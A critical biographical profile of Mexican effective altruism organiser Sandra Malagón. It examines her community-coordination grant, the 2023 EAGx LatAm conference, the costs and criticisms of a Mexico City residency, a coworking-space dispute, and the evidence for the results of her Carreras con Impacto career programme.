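# Sandra Malagón: organising effective altruism in Mexico and leading Carreras con Impacto

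## Who is Sandra Malagón, and what did they do as coordinator of the Spanish-speaking community?

Sandra Malagón is a Mexican organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Malagón coordinated the movement's Spanish-speaking community from 2021 until early February 2023, and then led Carreras con Impacto (CCI, "Careers with Impact"), a training and mentoring programme that prepares Latin American students for careers in reducing risks from AI, in biosecurity and in related fields. Malagón's work on AI safety consists of finding and training people who may go on to do research or policy work. They have published little on AI itself. Under the username SMalagon, they wrote or co-wrote eight posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, between August 2022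 and August 2024, including two that co-authors published. The posts cover a residency, two conferences, a meet-up in London, coworking spaces, a call for academic papers and outreach to students.

Malagón's Forum profile, SMalagon, has no biography, and the reports that Malagón and colleagues have published on their programmes do not cover Malagón's education, earlier jobs or first contact with EA.

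### The movement and its funders

EA covers many causes. *Aparta la fecha*, the announcement of a 2026 conference in Mexico City, lists global health and development, artificial intelligence (AI), animal welfare and reducing extreme poverty. Malagón's later work belongs to the part of EA that focuses on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), events that could severely harm people worldwide. *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks*, a briefing from ORCG, an observatory devoted to these risks, gives a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war as examples, and also covers risks from AI.

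Community building is the movement's term for recruiting, teaching and connecting members, whether paid or unpaid. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers building EA a pressing problem, and guesses that doubling the spending on it would bring the movement about 10% of the way to its potential benefits. It advises readers to treat this view with caution because 80,000 Hours is an EA organisation. One common form of community building is the EAGx conference, which a local team organises with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that helps EA groups and events around the world.

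Most of the money came from a few funders. The EA Infrastructure Fund makes grants, many of them small, to people who run groups, courses and events. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now named Coefficient Giving, funded the Infrastructure Fund and later supported Malagón's programme directly. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto mentorship program and online courses* records that direct support. The FTX Future Fund distributed money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. By then, Malagón was running a residency in Mexico City on a Future Fund grant, which Malagón's *Mexico EA Fellowship* (2022) acknowledges.

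### The 2021 grant

Spanish speakers had tried to organise before Malagón took the post. The entrepreneur Pablo Melchor co-founded EA Spain in 2018, according to the introduction to *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with him on the Forum. Others had started groups in Argentina and elsewhere.

Jaime Sevilla, director of the AI research organisation Epoch and a member of the community, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, Sevilla (2022) recalls that organisers occasionally met online to discuss the situation, and that the Argentine and Spanish groups merged their workspaces on Slack, a chat platform. Neither step helped for long. Capable people joined in those years, but Sevilla thinks the community languished because nobody was responsible for it.

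Sevilla opens the post by calling it "fanboying and biased", and has disclosed elsewhere, but not in the post, a romantic relationship with Malagón. The post's praise, such as calling Malagón "our fearless captain", should therefore count for little. Its counts of courses and groups deserve more trust, because eight other members commented on the post before publication and several of them ran those activities. However, the post compliments all eight by name, so this was not an outside check.

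In the summer of 2021 Malagón and Laura González applied for a grant to work on the community professionally. The Infrastructure Fund gave them $43,308 for twelve months to "coordinate and grow the EA Spanish speakers community and its projects", according to its report *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). Both were to work part-time, for a combined 1.125 full-time posts, which comes to about $38,500 for a full-time year. In the same round the fund paid $46,800 for one full-time organiser in Boston, who was also to do some biosecurity research, and $18,368 for one in Denmark.

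The grant was slightly larger than the fund's average for the round, which was about $40,500 (42 grants for a total of $1.7 million). The fund was not very selective, accepting 71% of the applications it assessed in full. It assessed local organisers by talking to them and reading their plans. The grant paid two people to work on a job that volunteers had been doing in their spare time.

### Growth up to December 2022

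Sevilla reported that by December 2022, about a year and a half later, the coordinators had run about 40 cohorts of an online introductory course in Spanish. The course reached about 150 people, so cohorts averaged fewer than four people. Two university groups, in Bogotá and Santiago, grew partly out of it. Sevilla also listed two student camps, in Mexico and Colombia, and dedicated local leaders in Mexico, Colombia and Chile. Activity on the shared Slack workspace had risen sevenfold since 2020.

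Other people did much of this work, either with Malagón or on their own. Sevilla credits the courses and camps to Malagón and González together, without saying how they divided them. The Mexico City residency, which Malagón conceived and ran, is the only item credited to them alone. González led the translation of the *EA Handbook* and other core texts into Spanish, and supported the translation of EA books. The university groups owed their start "in no small part" to local organisers Alejandro Acelas, Laura Arana, Agustín Covarrubias and David Solar. Jaime Andrés Fernández led the community in Colombia, Claudette Salinas and Michelle Bruno led it in Mexico, and a student group at the Universidad Católica led it in Chile, all with the coordinators' support. Ángela Aristizábal, who had been organising in Colombia, ran a separate programme for young professionals.

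Other Spanish-language work also received funding at the time. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *September-December 2021*, report a grant of $85,000, almost twice what the two coordinators received, to Ayuda Efectiva, Melchor's donation platform, which also maintained the Spanish-language EA website and newsletter. Another $4,500 paid for a laptop, a phone and other equipment for Adriana Arauzo, who planned to help with projects for the Spanish-speaking community.

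It is therefore hard to say how much of the growth would have happened without Malagón and González. The course figures are the strongest evidence that they made a difference, because somebody had to organise 40 cohorts and the earlier volunteers had not kept such work going. The Slack figure is much weaker evidence, because Sevilla does not say what counts as activity or how low the starting level was, and a sevenfold rise from a nearly silent workspace would be a small achievement. The baseline year, 2020, also precedes the grant, so some of the rise may have come before the coordinators started. The merger of the Argentine and Spanish workspaces could account for another part, depending on when it took place. EA as a whole also had a lot of new money in these years. The Infrastructure Fund expected to award more than 2.7 times as much in 2021 as in 2020. Sevilla does not compare the growth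 with that of, say, the Portuguese-speaking community over the same months, which would help to separate the coordinators' effect from the general boom.

### EAGx LatAm, January 2023

The largest event of Malagón's time as coordinator was EAGx LatAm, held in Mexico City on 6–8 January 2023. It was the first EA conference in Latin America, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our first conferences in Latin America and India* (2023) notes. The organising team's announcement, *Save the date EAGx LatAm*, named Malagón and González as lead organisers. It explained that the region needed its own conference because Latin Americans faced visa problems and expensive, awkward flights to EA events in the United States or Europe, so they and the rest of the movement missed the chance to meet each other.

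A team of six, including Malagón, eventually ran EAGxLatAm 2023 and signed its retrospective, *What Has EAGxLatAm 2023 Taught Us* (Ikta, AmAristizabal and colleagues, 2023). The team did not specify who did which part. The conference drew 223 people, 46 of them speakers, from 30 countries. About 32% came from Mexico, 13% from the United States, 12% from Colombia and 7% from Brazil, according to *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*. Respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.08 out of 10 on average, higher than for any of the movement's main EA Global conferences in 2022.

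The organisers reported several problems. They had expected 350 people and booked a venue for that number, with food for 300. Only 283 registered, and 60 of those did not come, about twice the share the team had planned for. The six organisers did not meet as a team until a month and a half before the event, and they opened applications too late to react when few good ones came in. They had chosen the venue expecting to pay for many travellers from outside the region, but had to limit spending after FTX collapsed. The conference also fell when the staff who approved travel grants were on holiday. Several applicants heard nothing until it was over, and had to borrow from their families or cancel. The event was meant to bring Latin Americans in, but many participants wanted more talks in Spanish.

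The conference cost about $243,000 excluding the team's wages, or $1,089 per participant. Travel grants took almost half of it. Ikta and colleagues judged the result by dividing the budget by the number of new connections, meaning people a participant would feel comfortable approaching later. They report 1,079 connections at $225 each, and 9.68 connections per participant. These figures agree only if every connection belongs to two participants (1,079 × 2 ÷ 223 = 9.68), so $225 is the cost per pair of people connected. Adding up the connections each participant reported would halve the cost per connection for the same result, which matters when comparing events.

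There are other reasons not to rely on the number. It is based on 69 feedback forms, from fewer than a third of those present, and people who enjoyed a conference may be more willing to fill in a form about it. The published results are also slightly inconsistent. The retrospective reports that 77% of participants made more than ten connections and 16% made more than twenty, which would make the average at least about 10, but the stated average is 9.68. This suggests that the figure is rough. Ikta and colleagues said they did not know whether $225 was good value, and offered it as a baseline for later events.

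The first edition proved useful as a baseline. *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective* reports more than 1,500 connections at a cost of $83 each, 63% less than the year before, with nearly half the content in Spanish. The March 2026 conference was the fourth in Mexico City in four years. Malagón and the other founders can fairly claim to have started a lasting event, even though the first edition was expensive for its size.

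### The resignation

Malagón resigned as coordinator in early February 2023, a few weeks after the conference. Sevilla wrote that June that Malagón had stepped down after a series of incidents in which they felt pressured to work with a community member they were not comfortable with. González also left, to concentrate on other projects, and nobody replaced them. According to Sevilla, Malagón's post was full-time by then and González's was part-time, whereas the 2021 grant was for both to work part-time.

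Activity on the Slack workspace stopped growing at about the time Malagón left. Sevilla connects the two, but adds that the effect is hard to separate from those of the FTX collapse and the sex scandals in the wider movement, which happened in the same few months. In a Forum comment, SMalagon recalls that organisers in much of the world cancelled their outreach because of the FTX scandal, and that the community activities planned for Mexico City were cancelled too. Without outreach, fewer newcomers would have reached the workspace whoever was coordinating it. The conference and the residency had also just ended, and some quiet is to be expected after two such gatherings. González's departure may also have contributed.

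The local groups remained active but no longer had a common direction. In mid-2023 the student organisers in Bogotá were running a fellowship with talks on EA causes, the Chilean group had held an AI safety event at which 40 participants submitted 13 projects, and an organiser in Barcelona had won a part-time grant. Half a year earlier there had seemed to be a single community, but Sevilla now saw an ecosystem of independent projects, some with momentum and others languishing. Malagón's own project was Carreras con Impacto, which had started with the student camps of 2022 and which they now began to rebuild as a set of online courses.

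## What did the Mexico City fellowship achieve, and whom did it serve?

The Mexico City fellowship was a residency that ran from 1 November 2022 to 30 January 2023. In the announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship*, Malagón invited EA members from around the world to work remotely from Mexico City while supporting the community there. The organisers planned to host about 35 people at a time, with 20 fellows staying the full three months and visitors filling the other places for two to four weeks each. Residents would get a private room, a desk in a shared office, and weekday breakfast and lunch for free, and some would get help with travel. The money came from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which let selected individuals direct some of the fund's grants.

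In return, fellows would spend 4–8 hours a month on community work, such as giving talks at universities, mentoring younger fellows or helping at student camps. Over the three months, twenty fellows would have contributed 240–480 hours, or about 6–12 weeks of one person's full-time work. That is not much for a programme of this size, so most of the benefit to Latin Americans had to come from meeting the residents.

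Malagón wanted to bring together experienced professionals from the international community and "promising Spanish speakers". The organisers expected English to be common in the activities, although they estimated that only 10% of people in Mexico speak it. A commenter suggested holding some sessions only in Spanish, because many people who can manage in English speak up more readily in their own language. People who already lived in Mexico City could apply for a desk without accommodation.

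### What happened

Malagón posted a retrospective on 1 October 2023, eight months after the residency ended. The residency had hosted 102 people from 25 countries, but only 11 were fellows, about half the number planned. The other 91 were visitors. Malagón did not explain the shortfall, which meant fewer people had agreed to do community work and would be in the city long enough to get to know local members.

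Malagón wrote that including local participants also became harder after the organisers cancelled their events in the city following the FTX collapse. Residents could organise activities among themselves instead, and several did.

About a third of the participants were Latin American. Malagón gave the share as 32% "of the fellows", but there were only 11 fellows, and no whole number of them makes 32%. The figure probably covers all 102 people who stayed, since 33 of them would be 32%. Malagón did not say how many were Mexican.

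Sevilla took part in the residency, and his relationship with Malagón is a reason to treat his assessment with some caution. He thought the team ran the programme competently but that it fell short of its original purpose, which he understood was to be a catalyst for a community in Mexico City. By the end, Malagón had resigned as coordinator and the local coordinators had stepped back from community building, so nobody was in a position to follow it up.

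### The cost of a connection

The residency cost $332,596, or $3,261 per participant. Housing cost $118,100, food $88,000, flights $58,900, the office $41,900, and activities and other expenses $25,696. Asking residents with well-paid remote jobs to contribute to their rent could have saved a good deal.

Malagón also gave a weekly cost of about $602 per person, excluding flights. Dividing the remaining $273,696 among 35 places for 13 weeks gives this figure, so it is accurate only if all 35 places were filled throughout. If the average stay was four weeks, as Malagón also reported, the cost was about $671 per person per week.

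Like the organisers of EAGx LatAm, Malagón judged the programme mainly by its cost per connection. Participants made 714 new connections, which works out at $466 each. The retrospective's opening summary gives $371 without explanation. Excluding flights does not account for the difference, because it lowers the cost only to $383.

Malagón compared the $466 with the $225 that Ikta and colleagues had reported for the January 2023 conference, and conceded that the residency might look expensive. The real gap may be wider, because the $225 is based on counting each pair of people once, and Malagón did not say whether the $466 is too. *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team halved its totals in 2023 and 2024 to avoid counting pairs twice, but stopped in 2025 to match other EA conferences. The residency's total of 714 is exactly seven per participant,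 which could be an average of seven counted in full or an average of fourteen cut in half.

| Event | Spending | Cost per connection, as published | Cost per connection, without halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City fellowship, 2022–23 | $332,596 | $466 (summary: $371) | $466, or $233 if the 714 was already halved |
| EAGx LatAm, January 2023 | $242,732 | $225 | $112 |
| EAGx LatAm, February 2024 | $126,849 | $83 | $41 |
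| EAGxCDMX, March 2025 | $120,849 | $70.50 | $70.50 |

On a like-for-like basis, a connection at the residency cost two to four times as much as one at the 2023 conference and about six to eleven times as much as one at the 2024 conference. The 2025 figure includes the organisers' pay, which the 2023 and 2024 figures leave out. Malagón's breakdown has no separate line for wages.

Malagón's defence was that most of the residency's connections were close and formed over more days than a conference lasts. This is plausible, because people who share a house and an office for a month learn more about each other than people who talk for half an hour between sessions, and one such contact could well be worth several made at a conference. But Malagón published no measure of closeness, which the comparison depends on. The organisers of the 2024 conference did ask about the quality of connections,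 and reported that participants described 42% of theirs as meaningful. The two 2022–23 figures may also overlap, because the fellows were automatically invited to the January conference and could have reported people they met there in both surveys.

What people did afterwards would be a better test. One commenter on the retrospective asked Malagón whether they knew of any concrete actions that had resulted from the connections, but got no reply in the thread. Sevilla mentioned one result, a lead for a hire at Epoch. Malagón wrote in February 2024 that the residency had shown them how such contact benefits people from underrepresented communities and their careers, but gave no examples.

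### What participants thought

About 40 people, roughly two-fifths of the participants, answered a question about whether they would recommend the fellowship. Their average score was 8.48 out of 10, lower than the 9.08 for the January conference. Of those who answered, 42.5% gave a 10 and 12.5% gave less than 7.

The survey also asked about satisfaction with seven aspects of the programme, and these answers are more informative:

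| Aspect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Mexico City as the location | 95% |
| Selection of fellows and visitors | 87.5% |
| Support from the organisers | 80% |
| Office | 77.5% |
| Activities | 70% |
| Housing | 65% |
| Food | 57.5% |

The average was 76%. Participants liked the city and each other, and were least happy with food and housing, the two largest costs. Some complained of unreliable internet and noise at night. Malagón wrote that the noise was worse than expected and that suitable buildings at a reasonable price were hard to find. In a September 2022 comment on the announcement, a guest already staying in the building had warned that a nearby bar or club disturbed a few of the rooms.

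Three in ten respondents valued the fellowship at more than $10,000, about three times its average cost per person. These were only perhaps twelve people, estimating the value of something they had received free. Forty percent said they would consider moving to Mexico City if it had an established EA hub, but no such hub existed.

### A participant's criticisms and Malagón's replies

A participant who had answered the survey left the most detailed criticism in a comment under the retrospective. They praised the team's logistics and the friendships formed across continents, but thought participants saw more room for improvement than Malagón had suggested.

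The participant first objected to how Malagón had presented the scores. The summary said 42.5% of participants had "rated the fellowship 10/10", but the question was whether they would recommend it to a friend. The participant had given a high score because any friend would enjoy a month in Mexico City with flights and rent paid, but they would have scored their own satisfaction lower. Malagón thanked them and promised to check whether the problem lay in translation or interpretation. The participant was right, and the lower scores for housing and food support the objection.

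The participant thought the programme needlessly expensive because both the housing and the office were in one of the city's most upscale districts. Malagón agreed that it had been expensive, and said the organisers had published the costs so that others could compare similar programmes. That is a good reason to publish the figures, and few organisers publish so much detail, but it does not explain why the residency had to be in that district. In October 2022, before anyone had moved in, a commenter with family roots in Peru had already urged the fellows to live among working-class or middle-class Mexicans and avoid wealthy areas.

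The participant also recalled applying to a programme that would help the Mexican community and establish the city as an EA hub. Most residents were not Mexican, and many had little to do with local members. The participant accepted some of the blame for not seeking Mexicans out, but thought the organisers should have done more to bring people together. Malagón replied that the team had to cancel the outreach because of the FTX scandal, which was beyond its control. She also said the programme had never been only for Mexicans, since its purpose was to connect Latin Americans with the international community.

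Both answers are partly right. The announcement described contact between Latin Americans and the international community as a goal. But it also opened by asking people to come and support the existing community, and called Mexico City a leading candidate for a new hub, so the participant had not misread it. The collapse of FTX explains the cancelled talks, but it does not fully explain who was living in the house, because applications had closed on 20 September and Malagón had promised answers by the 24th, more than a month before FTX failed. Malagón's list of improvements included inviting more local people, which would have strengthened ties in the city and saved on flights.

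The participant also had a smaller complaint about food, saying that about half the catered meals at the office contained meat, although EA conferences serve only plant-based food, and that people had heard no reason for this. Malagón replied that some residents had asked for other options, that the team did not want to impose a diet, and that vegan food was always available. This explanation answers the complaint, though the participant evidently had not heard it at the time. Malagón conceded that the team could have communicated better, but said participants were responsible for reading what they received and for asking questions.

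The hardest criticism to answer was the participant's calculation that about $330,000 could instead have employed eight full-time community builders in Latin America for a year at $40,000 each. That salary is realistic, since the 2021 grant to Malagón and González came to about $38,500 for a full-time year. The residency cost almost eight times as much as that whole grant.

Malagón thought the comparison unfair because funding had been available for both at the time, and several people in the movement had grants for such work. This partly justifies the 2022 decision, since turning down the residency grant would not necessarily have produced eight salaries. It does not answer the participant's wider point that funders should hold residencies to this standard in general. After FTX failed there was much less money, and spending on housing was more likely to reduce funding for something else.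 But the participant's alternative would have required eight good organisers, who are hard to find. When Malagón and González left the coordination team, nobody replaced them.

### The coworking space in Condesa

A year after the residency, Malagón herself objected to a project in an expensive district. In *Coworking space in Mexico City*, posted on 14 February 2024, Aristizábal and Fernández (2024) asked whether organisations or individuals would like to share an office in Condesa, a fashionable central neighbourhood. They were using it for the AI Futures Fellowship, an eight-week programme on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* describes the programme as based at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. Aristizábal and Fernández hoped to keep the office for later rounds of the fellowship and have others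 use it between rounds.

On 20 February SMalagon asked on the Forum whether coworking spaces in poorer countries should be set up with or without local members, and the next day they raised objections in a comment on the proposal itself. Malagón, by then directing an organisation with an all-Mexican staff, estimated that a place there would at least double what the organisation spent on an office. They also feared that an address in a gentrified area would harm their work with public institutions such as the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and attract criticism in the press.

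Malagón's most serious objection was that local people faced discrimination in the neighbourhood and that incidents had been reported at this coworking space in particular, though they described no specific incident. Michelle Bruno, one of the organisers of the Mexican community, supported Malagón in the thread, citing online reviews and conversations with people who had been there. Aristizábal replied on 22 February that they knew of no discrimination there, that most of the staff were Mexican and had been welcoming, and that Malagón had never visited the office. They asked anyone who knew of an incident to report it. The exchange did not settle whether there had been discrimination.

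The concern about gentrification has firmer support. TecScience reports a study of four neighbourhoods, including Condesa, in which the number of homes for rent on Airbnb rose from 2,898 in 2019 to 5,033 in 2023. Researchers also documented evictions from whole buildings that owners then converted into short-term lets. These findings explain why a Mexican organisation might worry about being seen there, but they are not evidence of how any one office treats its visitors.

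Aristizábal mainly answered that the office belonged to a university programme devoted only to AI. It was not an EA space, many of the fellows were not in the movement, and the programme was not trying to build a community in Mexico. Aristizábal added that the space was cheaper than it looked, because the team would otherwise have needed another employee to arrange catering and events, and that an international neighbourhood had advantages for visitors from other poor countries who did not speak Spanish.

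Malagón replied that they had never questioned the choice of office for the AI fellowship. They objected that Aristizábal and Fernández were now using the movement's own forum to invite others to join, and that the office would become the main meeting place for people in the field whether or not anyone called it an EA space. They added that Mexican members had proposed their own coworking project the year before, and that Aristizábal had reviewed it and advised against it. According to Bruno, those members had ruled out Condesa because it was expensive and hard for city residents to reach.

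Malagón had the stronger argument on this point, because a reply about what suits the fellowship does not address who else would use the office. But in their question to the Forum, they assumed that this could be the only place in Mexico for contact with the international community, when the proposal was an exploratory survey by two people with a lease to fill. The proposers later closed the form, saying their plans were changing quickly.

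In both episodes, Malagón valued contact between Latin Americans and people from abroad, and did not want a space for Mexicans alone. In 2024 they added that local members should help choose the place and be able to afford it, and they asked foreigners whether they would still come if an office were 20% less comfortable.

By that standard, Malagón's own residency did poorly. It was also in an upscale district, most of the residents were foreign, and many barely met the local members. When the participant complained of this, Malagón answered that the programme had never been only for Mexicans, which is close to what Aristizábal later told Malagón. But the residency was free and temporary, while the Condesa office might have become a lasting hub that local organisations had to pay to use. Malagón may also have changed their mind. Bruno recalled that members had raised the same concerns during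 the residency, but Malagón did not mention the residency's location when criticising Condesa.

Putting local people first also has drawbacks, as the later conferences show. The 2025 conference, held at UNAM's science museum, had 67% of its talks in Spanish and less money for travel. Ikta and colleagues report that about 50 applicants cancelled for lack of funding and that fewer people came from other Latin American countries, although the savings helped pay for a separate conference in Brazil.

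## What is Carreras con Impacto, and what do its results show?

Carreras con Impacto (CCI) began as two student camps and became a set of online courses. After the courses, a few students work with a mentor to complete a first project, such as a research paper or a policy proposal.

### The camps of 2022

The first camp took place in Mexico in March 2022 and the second in Colombia that October. Around the end of the year, Sevilla posted a funding appeal and put the total cost so far at $90,000. By his count, about eight participants had changed careers or won grants from EA organisations as a result, and about 25 students had become involved in local or university EA groups. The total cost works out to about $11,250 for each of the eight participants.

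Sevilla described the eight cases as counterfactual, meaning they would not have happened without the camps, but did not explain how anyone had judged this. He was not an independent evaluator, since he was close to Malagón, who also commented on the draft. He made the count only a few months after the Colombian camp, too early to tell whether a change of career would last. The count also mixes career changes with grants, which may pay for only a few months' work. If half of the eight would have taken the same step anyway, the cost per case doubles to $22,500.

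In mid-2023 Sevilla wrote that the camps had reached and supported talented people about as cheaply as 80,000 Hours, though on a much smaller scale. He gave no calculation, and eight cases are too few for a useful comparison.

In the appeal, the organisers asked for $200,000 to continue in 2023, partly online and partly in person. Their targets were 20 people with grants from EA organisations or jobs at them, and 120 students involved in groups. That is $10,000 per grant or job, so they expected a bigger programme to cost about as much per success as the camps had.

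### The move online

After resigning as coordinator, Malagón spent the first half of 2023 designing online courses, and received a planning grant from Open Philanthropy to develop a programme on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy later recommended a larger grant of $189,000 for CCI's mentorship programme and Spanish-language online courses, from the part of its budget for bringing more people into work on these risks.

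It is unclear which cohorts the $189,000 grant paid for. In August 2024 the team was still looking for money to operate over the following year. If the grant met that need, it paid for later students rather than those whose results CCI had just published. Any cost per result calculated from the grant would therefore be a guess. The results post contains no budget, although Malagón's report on the Mexico City fellowship had itemised its costs in enough detail for a participant to dispute them.

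The programme has two phases. According to Carreras con Impacto, students start with an eight-hour introductory course on the world's most pressing problems and how to choose a career that helps with them. They then take a 16-hour advanced course over eight weeks, with theory, case studies and exercises on catastrophic risks.

Students who have taken the courses can propose a project. Those the team selects work on it with a mentor for 14 weeks, at least ten hours a week. They start by defining a question and finish with a specific product and a written report. The mentoring phase takes at least 140 hours, almost six times as long as the two courses together, and probably accounts for most of what CCI can do for a student's career.

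### From 1,449 applications to ten projects

Malagón and three colleagues, Miguel Alvarado, Michelle Bruno and Alison Díaz, published the results on 21 August 2024. They cover the online courses and the first cohort of mentees:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the courses | 1,449 | – |
| Accepted | 351 | 24% |
| Finished the course (67.23% of those accepted) | about 236 | 67% |
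| Project proposals | 62 | 26% |
| Projects accepted for mentoring | 10 | 16% |
| Projects on AI | 3 | 30% |

Fewer than one application in 140 led to a mentored project. The percentages are approximate because the first line counts applications, so a student who applied to both courses may be counted twice. Some people who finished a course may also have applied for the second cohort, which was already under way when the results came out.

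The figures show strong demand. In a reply under the post, Alvarado wrote that most applications came from people outside EA circles, which was an achievement for organisers whose earlier online course had reached about 150 people. But the number of applicants doesn't measure what the programme achieved. The post describes what the mentees did next, but not what happened to the roughly 226 people who finished a course without entering the first mentoring cohort, who make up the great majority of CCI's students.

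Besides the three AI projects, Carreras con Impacto listed two on biosecurity, one on nuclear weapons, three on communication and one on child nutrition. Lilith Díaz worked on an epidemiological library, and Gabriela Paredes studied how genetic sequencing could help Latin America and the Caribbean detect dangerous pathogens. Ashley Marte examined Russia's absence from a nuclear arms treaty. The communication projects included a podcast by Alba Moreno on the role of law in catastrophic risks.

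### The AI projects and their authors

Ana Sofía Jiménez asked what Latin America could learn from the European Union about protecting biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, from misuse by AI systems. Jose Gelves evaluated the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, as a way of opening up AI research to more people. Both are policy projects that don't deal directly with catastrophic risk, though access to computing power affects who can do safety research.

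Fernando Avalos's project, the only technical one, aimed to reproduce with open-source tools a method for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder learns to rebuild those numbers from a long list of "features", with only a few active at a time. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a given feature and checks whether they share a recognisable concept. Avalos's forum profile lists the published result as a partial replication. Reproducing recent work is a sensible exercise for a beginner, who can compare the results with the original.

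Avalos and Gelves later co-founded AI Safety Initiative Colombia, apparently the group now called AI Safety Colombia. The group describes itself as a community of professionals and students who want to reduce existential risks and long-term problems caused by AI, through technical and governance work. The website of LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety, lists Avalos and Gelves as its board members for Colombia, alongside others from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador. Avalos, who has since died, also became a research engineer at ORCG, the observatory on catastrophic risks.

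*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Colombian group's work. Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research competitions, held this one at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Gelves organised the Bogotá site, where 33 people attended and 25 of them submitted a report. Their projects won two of the six prizes and two honourable mentions, out of 216 entries worldwide. One winning team built a dataset of drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia, and the other studied which steps in a model's reasoning produce social bias. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting Gelves's unpaid work or the prizes and judging, which Apart covered.

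This is the best evidence that CCI's mentees have gone on to do something substantial. Gelves was one of ten people in the first cohort, and two years later was bringing dozens of newcomers into the field. But it is uncertain how much credit CCI deserves. Gelves thanks Alejandro Acelas for regular advice, and Acelas helped organise the student groups of 2022, before CCI had online courses. Gelves also writes that neither Gelves nor most of the participants had done AI safety research before, so Gelves evidently does not count the CCI project as such research. CCI's contribution may have been to introduce Gelves to the field and to people in it.

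The same forum profile shows that Avalos also took an introductory EA course and a separate course on AI safety, attended an EAGx conference and received career coaching from 80,000 Hours. CCI may well have been the decisive step, but one of the others could also have led Avalos to AI safety.

Gelves describes another difficulty for any programme of this kind. The Bogotá site had 179 applicants for about 40 places, and 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety, though Gelves advises treating that figure with caution. A lack of organisers' time limited the group, because a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere did nearly all the work. Gelves adds that most of Colombia's best technical people in the field live abroad. CCI can train more students, but the region has few paid jobs for them.

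### How strong is the evidence?

CCI's main evidence of its own effect is a survey of its first cohort. Of the mentees, 63.6% reported that they would not otherwise have learned about catastrophic risks or how to compare causes, and 72.7% that they would not have carried out their project. These percentages match seven and eight people out of eleven, but the post lists only ten projects, with one author each. An eleventh mentee may have dropped out or gone unlisted, but CCI does not explain the difference.

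With so few people, one changed answer would move either figure by nine percentage points. Students can judge fairly well whether they would have spent 140 hours on a particular project without a mentor and a deadline, and "no" is a believable answer. They are less able to judge whether they would have come across an idea some other way in the next few years. Neither question is about careers, which are the purpose of the programme.

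Students rated their likelihood of recommending the courses at 9.4 out of 10 and the mentoring at 9.2, and mentees rated the programme's impact at 9. CCI also asked mentees to rate five statements about the organisation, including that they could express opinions freely and felt safe and respected, and reported an overall score of 10. If that is an average, every mentee gave every statement a 10. This suggests that nobody had a serious complaint, but the mentees were rating people who could recommend them for courses and jobs, and CCI does not mention whether the answers were anonymous.

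The post describes what seven of the ten mentees did next. Avalos won a place at ML4Good, an AI safety training camp. Marte joined another programme on global challenges, and Paredes, with CCI's support, got into a course on genomic surveillance in Costa Rica. Moreno decided to take a degree in international law. Most of these are further steps in education, as one would expect from students a few months after a course, and none is a paid job. Sevilla had judged the 2022 camps by career changes and grants, but the 2024 post gives no total for either, so we can't tell whether the online programme achieved more for its money than the camps did.

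A comparison group would help most in judging whether the mentoring made a difference. The team chose 10 of 62 proposals, presumably the best ones, and the people selected might have done well without mentoring. CCI could follow up the ten rejected applicants who came closest to selection and see how many were working on catastrophic risks two years later. This would take little work, since CCI already has their proposals. Melanie Brennan, an EA organiser in Barcelona, suggested in a comment that the team publish a follow-up after 6–12 months to show the longer-term effects.

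### Cause neutrality and a focus on catastrophic risks

On 21 August 2024, fourteen minutes after CCI's results went up, Malagón praised "cause neutrality" in a comment on another Forum post. Cause neutrality means choosing which problem to work on by how much good one expects to do, without prior commitment to any one problem. Malagón wrote that it broadens people's perspective and helps them address the most pressing challenges with less bias. The comment replied to *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024), in which Zachary Robinson, the new head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, explained why the centre would promote EA's principles ahead of any single cause.

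Malagón was at the time running a programme for one group of causes, so it is fair to ask how the two fit together.

Robinson argued that many people begin by asking how to do more good with their careers, and that a campaign for a single cause might never catch their attention. He also argued that a community built on principles can change direction as knowledge improves, citing a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining EA. People who work on different problems can also learn from each other, and Robinson mentioned AI safety advocates who had asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation. These arguments apply fairly well to students, who have time to change their minds and may choose badly if they hear about only one kind of problem.

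Robinson also argued for specialising. Some causes may matter much more than others, and an organisation that concentrates on one can build up expertise and contacts. Separate organisations are also less exposed to each other's scandals, an advantage Malagón had reason to appreciate after the FTX collapse. One commenter, Yanni Kyriacos, reported that most newcomers to AI safety in Australia and New Zealand, perhaps three in four, no longer came through EA. Most of CCI's applicants also came from outside the movement, which suggests that the same approach can work in Latin America.

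Malagón's position is consistent if a neutral comparison of causes led to the focus on catastrophic risks, since a person can be neutral when choosing a cause and then specialise in it. CCI also gives students some room to compare causes themselves. Its introductory course covers global priorities in general, and one of the ten mentees, María José Guevara, worked on nutrition for young children in Bihar, India.

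That room is limited, though, because the advanced course covers only catastrophic risks. A student who concluded from the first course that animal welfare mattered most would find no equivalent course at CCI. Funding also encourages this focus. Robinson acknowledged that most of his centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks, and that it would feel wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CCI's $189,000 came from the same area of Open Philanthropy's work.

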